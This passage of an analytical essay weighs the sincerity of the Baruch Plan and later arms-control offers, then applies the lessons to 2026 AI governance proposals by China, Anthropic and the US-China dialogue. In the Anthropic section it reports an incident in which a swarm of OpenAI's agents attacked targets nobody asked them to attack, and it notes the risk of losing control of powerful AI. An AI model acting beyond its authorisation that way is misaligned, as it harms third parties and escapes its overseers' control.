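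The United States continued producing bombs throughout the talks. Baruch had said openly that it would, so this did not contradict the offer. However, officials had discussed a halt in November 1945, and a halt would have helped observers judge whether the offer was sincere. Its absence should therefore slightly lower our belief in American sincerity.

The secret uranium purchases are harder to reconcile with a sincere offer. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, General Groves thought they might stop the Soviet project altogether, while Baruch was proposing to put the same material under an international Authority. The buying continued during the negotiations. The papers listed in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* for the first half of 1946 include a British "Memorandum on Allocation" and several messages to and from the embassy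 in Belgium, which ruled the Congo and its mines.

A sincere government might have bought the uranium as insurance and handed its contracts to the Authority later. But the purchases were secret, so they could not have been a bargaining move to make Moscow more willing to sign. They suggest that Groves, at least, was planning for a long monopoly, though Baruch may not have been.

The American reply to counter-offers was also unpromising. Nogee thought the demand about the veto might have been a bargaining point, to be dropped if the Soviet Union accepted everything else, but the Americans never offered to drop it. He also thought the demand unnecessary, because the Charter's article on self-defence already allowed the Western powers to act against a violator. A useless condition that the other side is known to hate looks like a joker, a term included to make the other side refuse. But Baruch's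 military advisers did not think the condition useless, so an honest mistake is at least as likely.

The evidence that American officials prepared for the Soviets to accept is mixed. Baruch consulted leading senators and his staff discussed sites for the plants, but they had not decided what would eventually happen to the American bombs. Private papers show that officials expected a refusal but mostly were not trying to cause one.

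The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence research institute, finds "every sign" that the scheme for an international Authority "was seriously intended". That seems right about the consultants who devised it, but it is harder to say about the government as a whole, because some people in it supported the scheme for other reasons. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, for instance, that Byrnes set up the committee behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress.

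The evidence as a whole best fits a government that preferred to have its terms accepted but would give up almost nothing to get agreement, which makes the offer sincere, though only barely.

### Soviet conduct in 1946

Gromyko's offer required the Soviet Union to give up even less at the start, since it had no bombs to destroy and could have gone on building its plants. The Soviet bomb programme continued during the talks, as the American one did, but this is weak evidence for or against sincerity. The programme was also secret, so the Americans would hardly have noticed if Stalin had slowed it as a gesture, unless he had told them and let them check.

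The June offer's lack of detail about inspection is more telling. Gromyko left compliance for a committee to study and punishment to each country's own laws, so the Soviet state would have judged its own violations. Any Soviet diplomat who had read Baruch's speech, or the declaration Truman signed in November 1945, knew that the Americans would not give up their bombs without safeguards. A government that wanted them to accept its treaty had a strong reason to say something about how inspectors would work, while one that wanted only propaganda could avoid making promises by leaving it out.

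Moscow may not yet have decided in 1946 what it could tolerate. Its inspection scheme of June 1947 was more specific than its offer a year earlier, as we would expect if officials had still been working out their position. But a government that wanted an agreement quickly would probably not have taken a year.

Moscow responded to criticism more flexibly than Washington did. Between October and December 1946 it added control bodies to its proposals and gave up the veto over inspectors' daily work. Molotov's cables show that he proposed the control bodies to answer bad publicity, though an outside observer might have taken these changes as a good sign. Nogee describes how negotiators on both sides could safely move closer on one point as long as they kept another demand that the other side would not accept. For Moscow, that was the demand that a ban on atomic weapons come first.

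The Soviet delegates also gave much the same long, hostile speeches in every United Nations body. Nogee took this as a sign that they were addressing the public. A delegate who hoped to settle details would normally talk differently in a technical committee than in the General Assembly.

Americans had a further reason to discount Soviet gestures. Yoder argues that a rising state has an incentive to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, to avoid opposition until it is stronger. The Soviet Union was the rising state in atomic weapons, so even a fairly generous Soviet offer in 1946 would have left Washington wondering what Stalin would do once he had a bomb. The United States was at the height of its advantage and had more freedom to choose, so its conduct probably revealed more about its intentions than Soviet conduct did.

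By these tests, the Soviet offer of June looks more like propaganda than the American one. But Stalin did want the American bombs destroyed, and he would presumably have been delighted if Truman had accepted. It is unclear whether he would then have kept his side of the treaty, and nothing he did in 1946 gives much evidence either way.

### Open Skies and Gorbachev's cuts

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Time magazine later described this "Open Skies" proposal as a bold plan. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called it spying and refused.

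Eisenhower's offer seems to fail several of the tests. He gave up nothing in advance, and the exchange was less equal than it looked, because the Soviets could already learn much about the United States from published maps and newspapers. He had also approved the U-2 spy plane the previous November, and it began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Years later he said he had been sure the Soviets would refuse.

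Eisenhower's Open Skies offer was almost certainly sincere, though it was also good propaganda. He expected the Soviets to refuse, but that is not evidence that he wanted them to. A legal right to photograph Soviet bases would have been much more useful to him than secret flights that might end in a scandal, so he had good reason to prefer acceptance. He also responded constructively to a Soviet counter-proposal. In October 1955 he told the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that he could accept the ground inspection posts Moscow had suggested if they came with the flights.

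The United States was less welcoming on troop numbers. Nogee records that in May 1955 the Soviet Union adopted almost exactly the limits that the Western powers had proposed, but added a demand that states close their bases in other countries. The next year the United States rejected the same limits. Its negotiator, Harold Stassen, explained that the Soviet Union had accepted the figures without the conditions that originally went with them. Without that explanation, the American retreat would look like strong evidence of a propaganda offer. Observers therefore have to compare the conditions as well as the figures before deciding that a government has abandoned its own terms.

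Mikhail Gorbachev passes the tests far more clearly. In December 1987 he and President Reagan signed a treaty that, according to *Trust or verification?* by Wheeler, Baker and Considine, abolished an entire class of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than 1,800 missiles and the United States fewer than 900, and each admitted the other's inspectors. A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return, and would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

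Kydd uses Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet tank divisions as a main example of successful reassurance, because a leader who planned to attack or intimidate Western Europe would have badly needed those divisions and been unlikely to cut them. Sceptics in Washington could still say that the Soviet economy was forcing Gorbachev to save money, but that explains a smaller army better than it explains letting in American inspectors.

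The missile treaty also shows the danger of judging an offer insincere because it contains a joker, a term the other side is expected to reject. In 1981 Reagan proposed that the Soviet Union scrap missiles it had already deployed in return for an American promise not to deploy similar ones. Many critics thought he had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse for several years, but Gorbachev eventually accepted most of it, and the Americans went through with the deal.

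### Where the tests fail

The tests are least reliable when applied to a leader who wants an agreement but fears the other side, because the most convincing gestures are dangerous for an honest government too. Yoder considers this one of the main reasons why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one.

A sincere leader who is frightened may behave much like a propagandist. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a sincere but frightened leader would take the costly act with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, while a propagandist would still take it with probability 0.05. If an observer starts at even odds and sees no costly act, the probability of sincerity falls only to about 0.49. Both governments in 1946 had reason to be frightened, so historians should not read too much into the gestures that neither of them made.

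A patient propagandist can also pass some of the tests, particularly if a small sacrifice now promises a large advantage later. A government may pass some tests and fail others because people within it want different things. Truman was responsible both for Groves, who bought uranium, and for the consultants, who designed an Authority to take it over.

Rivals also have less evidence than historians do. In 1946 Stalin could watch the Bikini tests, read the Atomic Energy Act and see how Baruch answered Gromyko, but he had no access to the meetings Baruch's staff held in August and November, which provide the best evidence of American sincerity. Most of what he could see would have looked much the same if the offer had been propaganda.

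## What the dispute implies for offers by AI leaders

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan because they thought its history might help people govern later technologies, particularly artificial intelligence (AI). A few American companies now build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Since 2025 the Chinese government has offered its rivals a way to manage AI's dangers, an American company has offered another, and the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk.

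The lesson of 1946 for a leader in AI depends on why the atomic talks failed. If Washington hardly wanted its offer accepted, the next leader should prove its sincerity by giving up something valuable before its rival acts. If Stalin would have refused every offer, such a sacrifice would have achieved nothing, and a leader should instead find out what its rival wants and stay able to manage without an agreement. If mutual fear was decisive, a leader should work mainly on inspection that both sides can tolerate and on an order of steps that never leaves one side much more exposed than the other.

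The dispute gives AI leaders contradictory advice. Giving up part of a lead makes sense if the rival only doubts the leader's sincerity, but is reckless if the rival means to overtake the leader regardless. The evidence from 1946 doesn't settle which danger was greater, so the safest gestures are probably reversible ones, like the halt in bomb production that Truman never ordered.

### China's cooperation organisation

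In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that the organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and will work to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The report does not mention inspectors, limits on what anyone may build, or penalties.

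China therefore gave up very little. The offer may still be sincere, since Beijing would presumably like the United States to join a body based in Shanghai. It also suits China as the country that is behind in AI. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* reports that President Xi Jinping wanted AI to benefit more countries rather than stay under the control of a few.

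The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States. President Trump did not respond to the proposal by name in any of the speeches that the press reported from the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation of AI, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* adds that he promised not to let it happen. Without the United States, the 29 signatures do about as little to control frontier models as Baruch's ten votes did to control atomic energy without the Soviet Union.

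### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made a more specific offer. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to catch up. He was worried that AI was beginning to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

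Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

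Anthropic promised the evaluators access immediately, whatever its rivals did. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for a law and described further steps Anthropic had taken alone. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had had this access since mid-October. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

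Anthropic's training delay is better evidence of sincerity. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead if competitors gained the full six weeks. An executive who only wanted good publicity would probably have looked for a way to get it that gave up less of the company's lead.

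But Anthropic may have given up less than that by delaying. It wanted the time partly to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Punto Informatico reports that the company had found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. A company that has to repair its security anyway gives up less by waiting, as the Soviet Union did when it stopped its nuclear tests in 1958. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic had also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

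The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is between about a sixth and a quarter of what he recommends for everybody. The gap shows roughly how much Anthropic was willing to lose on its own. It is not necessarily hypocrisy, because waiting sets a company back much more when its competitors carry on.

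Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the same month, and a reputation for caution may have helped or hurt the sale. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had already noted the tension between the company's warnings and its search for investors. An offer that helps a company commercially can still be sincere, just as an offer with propaganda value could be in 1946.

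Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argued that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. If he is right, Anthropic may sincerely want its proposal accepted because acceptance would protect its position. Nogee similarly considered the Baruch Plan sincere partly because it would have served American interests so well. A company can answer a charge of insincerity by making a sacrifice in advance, but the sacrifice can't show that its terms are fair.

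### How the other companies and Trump replied

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but this did not commit him to anything. The Bulgarian report says that OpenAI also took some measures to slow its development of advanced models. OpenAI still kept releasing them, as did Anthropic. Freedom Bunker says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

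Altman's reply shows that companies can act faster than governments. He could match a concession almost at once, without winning over 64 senators. But a chief executive can withdraw a voluntary promise nearly as fast, and cannot bind his competitors or his country.

Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the companies promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. This is a commercial version of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, since an evaluator who sees enough to verify a company's promises may also learn how it trains its models. The two companies at least share a legal system, so they can make an evaluator sign a contract and sue if it leaks, but no court could enforce such a contract between the United States and China.

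In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the quarrel between worried companies and fearless governments looked "a lot like Oppenheimer vs Truman". The resemblance is only partial, because Oppenheimer advised a government that owned the bomb, whereas Amodei and Altman run the companies that own the models and can delay their own work without Trump's permission.

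AI leaders cannot make an offer to China on behalf of the United States. Any agreement on Amodei's third step would need a president willing to sign it, and Trump has ruled out global regulation.

### The terms for China

Amodei's conditions for China would also make agreement difficult. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers).

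In his November essay, Amodei still wanted to maintain export controls while pursuing coordination with Beijing on safety. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic similarly argued, in a paper on competition with China up to 2028, that America and its allies should above all avoid wasting their advantage.

This advice is sensible if the Chinese government resembles Stalin's as the most pessimistic historians describe it. If Beijing would use any delay to overtake the United States, selling it chips in the hope of goodwill would be foolish. But if Beijing is mainly afraid, the conditions look like Baruch's stages, because China would submit to verification while the United States kept its advantage. Amodei's proposal is also vaguer than Baruch's, because the essays set no date or test for ending the chip restrictions.

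In a passage that Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and to keep China out of global governance of AI. Molotov made much the same accusation about the Baruch Plan in October 1946. A newspaper article is not a government's reply, and Beijing might have used this language about any American proposal, but this one's terms made the accusation easy to make.

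Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted. Wallace had put the same question to Truman, with the countries changed. Bauschard agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he complained that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it.

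### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After Trump received Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it AI.

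This arrangement resembles Stimson's direct approach of 1945 more than the Baruch Plan. Two leading powers are talking without smaller states present. They have started modestly, and neither has given up any models, chips or plans to build.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said he hoped the talks would lead the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

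Six days later the American government tightened its export controls. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

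The timing recalls the Bikini tests, which also went ahead during negotiations. Trump did make some allowance for Chinese feelings by putting off tougher limits and telling reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before arriving. He also suggested that the United States might sell China its current Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The United States would give up little by making such a concession then, so it would reveal little about American intentions.

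The Shenzhen meeting produced little. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Xinhua's more general account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account includes a way for one government to check on the other.

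BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on more than this. But according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout promised only greater cooperation on AI, and there was no major breakthrough. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

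Such small steps are poor evidence that either government is sincere, because a government that wanted only good publicity could take them too. They are also fairly safe. In the worked example about trust, a government that stood to lose 10 if its rival cheated had to be about 92 per cent sure of the rival before it would cooperate. If it stood to lose nothing, 50 per cent was enough. A government that exchanges warnings about accidents with its rival has close to nothing to lose, though the benefits are much smaller than those of a treaty.

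George Chen, a partner at a Washington-based consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that the United States and China might build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. Kydd's work suggests that small gestures can start the process, but that one government must eventually risk something a hostile government would refuse to risk.

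The dialogue could also prepare for a larger agreement before either government has decided whether it wants one. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that Washington use it to develop verification measures jointly with China. This advice is useful on nearly any account of 1946, because working on verification does not require giving up the lead early, and a government's willingness to discuss it in detail would be some evidence of its aims. Shils complained that the other delegates had far too little detailed discussion of this kind with Gromyko in 1947.

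### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons in 2026

Zaidi and Dafoe drew nine lessons from the atomic talks, and several have held up well. Most of the nine are about how people behave when they fear a new technology.

They warned that proposals that normally seem naive or extreme can quickly become respectable. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In 2023 Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, but by that September, two months after the employees' appeal, he was asking for one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently.

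Zaidi and Dafoe also found that people supported international control for very different reasons, and that their support could be tenuous or cynical. A company may favour slower progress because it fears an accident, wants to keep smaller competitors out, or needs time to secure its own systems. Companies with these different motives can make the same public statement, but they will probably behave differently once a rule starts to cost them money.

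Their finding that policymakers muddle through applies to Washington's treatment of China. The Trump administration was planning to share testing methods with Beijing while arguing internally over how tightly to restrict chips. According to HeadTopics, Bessent, who had presented the dialogue in public, was frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long to restrict certain exports. Chinese officials trying to infer a single American intention from this would have much the same difficulty as Soviet officials had in 1946.

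Congress may again decide how much an American offer is worth. Punto Informatico wrote that Amodei's chances of getting a law would improve in January 2027, when the Democrats take control, although Trump could veto it. A law would make promises like Anthropic's much harder to withdraw. It could also limit what a president can offer, as the Atomic Energy Act did, if Congress wrote it without considering negotiations.

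### Where the comparison with atomic energy breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe cautioned that atomic energy is in many ways a poor guide to AI. In the 1940s governments funded and controlled atomic research, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. The offers of 2026 support their caution. Amodei could delay a model that Trump did not want to delay, and an agreement between Trump and Xi would have little effect unless each could make the companies in his country obey it.

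No country has a monopoly on AI. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. In November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei put the usual lead at no more than six to twelve months. Both figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and a "lead" is harder to define for AI than for bombs. If the figures are even roughly right, the leader has months to bargain with, not the fifteen or twenty years that Groves imagined.

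In 1946, Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union was many years from a bomb made the Americans feel they could wait before bargaining. People now draw the opposite conclusion from a long lead. Zvi, for example, thinks the American lead over China in AI is larger than Amodei allows, and that the United States therefore has time to be careful. His argument also relies on an estimate of a rival's progress, which could be as wrong as Groves's was.

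The danger from AI is also less visible. Governments in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city and still failed to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe noted that AI might not produce such an example before governments tried to control it. The attack by OpenAI's agents is a partial exception, because it persuaded Amodei that companies must slow down. But he admitted it was easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

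#### Verification and copying

Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. A nuclear test can be detected from a distance, and inspectors can monitor the supply of uranium without disrupting much of the economy. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but the comparison is loose, as the American rule of November 2026 shows. A country needed uranium at its own plants to make a bomb, whereas a company can train a model on chips in another country. An inspector who counted every chip in China would still not know how much computing power Chinese companies were using.

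Copying is also a more serious problem with AI than it was with the bomb. Stalin had a stolen design but still needed years of work on uranium and reactors. Somebody who steals a model's weights has more or less the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Distillation is slower and less complete, but it doesn't require a thief inside the company. Any inspection agreement would therefore have to protect the weights from the inspectors too, or the leader would risk its whole advantage at every inspection.

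The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies cannot deal with risks on the scale Amodei describes. It wants a United Nations process to design verification methods that work between rivals with little trust, drawing on experience from arms control. It also proposes giving an international body the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This is partly a return to the approach of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, but it is harder because the AI equivalents of the dangerous atomic plants belong to companies and also serve millions of ordinary customers.

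#### How much an advantage is worth

Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, more bombs add little, so a rival that secretly builds ten extra gains little. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which the value of AI levels off in this way. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a small violation might grow into a large lead, and neither government could safely rule that out.

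This raises the trust that an agreement needs. In the worked example, if the loss from being cheated rises from 10 to 20, the confidence a government needs rises from about 92 per cent to about 95. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes could lower the required confidence again, if governments could verify compliance, because a cheat would have less chance to use one improvement to make the next before somebody noticed.

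Bauschard doubts that an advantage in AI is worth as much as this reasoning assumes. He asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination, and why people treat models as decisive while neglecting manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. If he is right, a frontier model is much less of a "winning weapon" than the bomb seemed to Baruch, and its owner could reasonably take larger risks to get an agreement. But he also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those other strengths. If it might lose control, the leader has a reason to want limits even if its rival never cheats.
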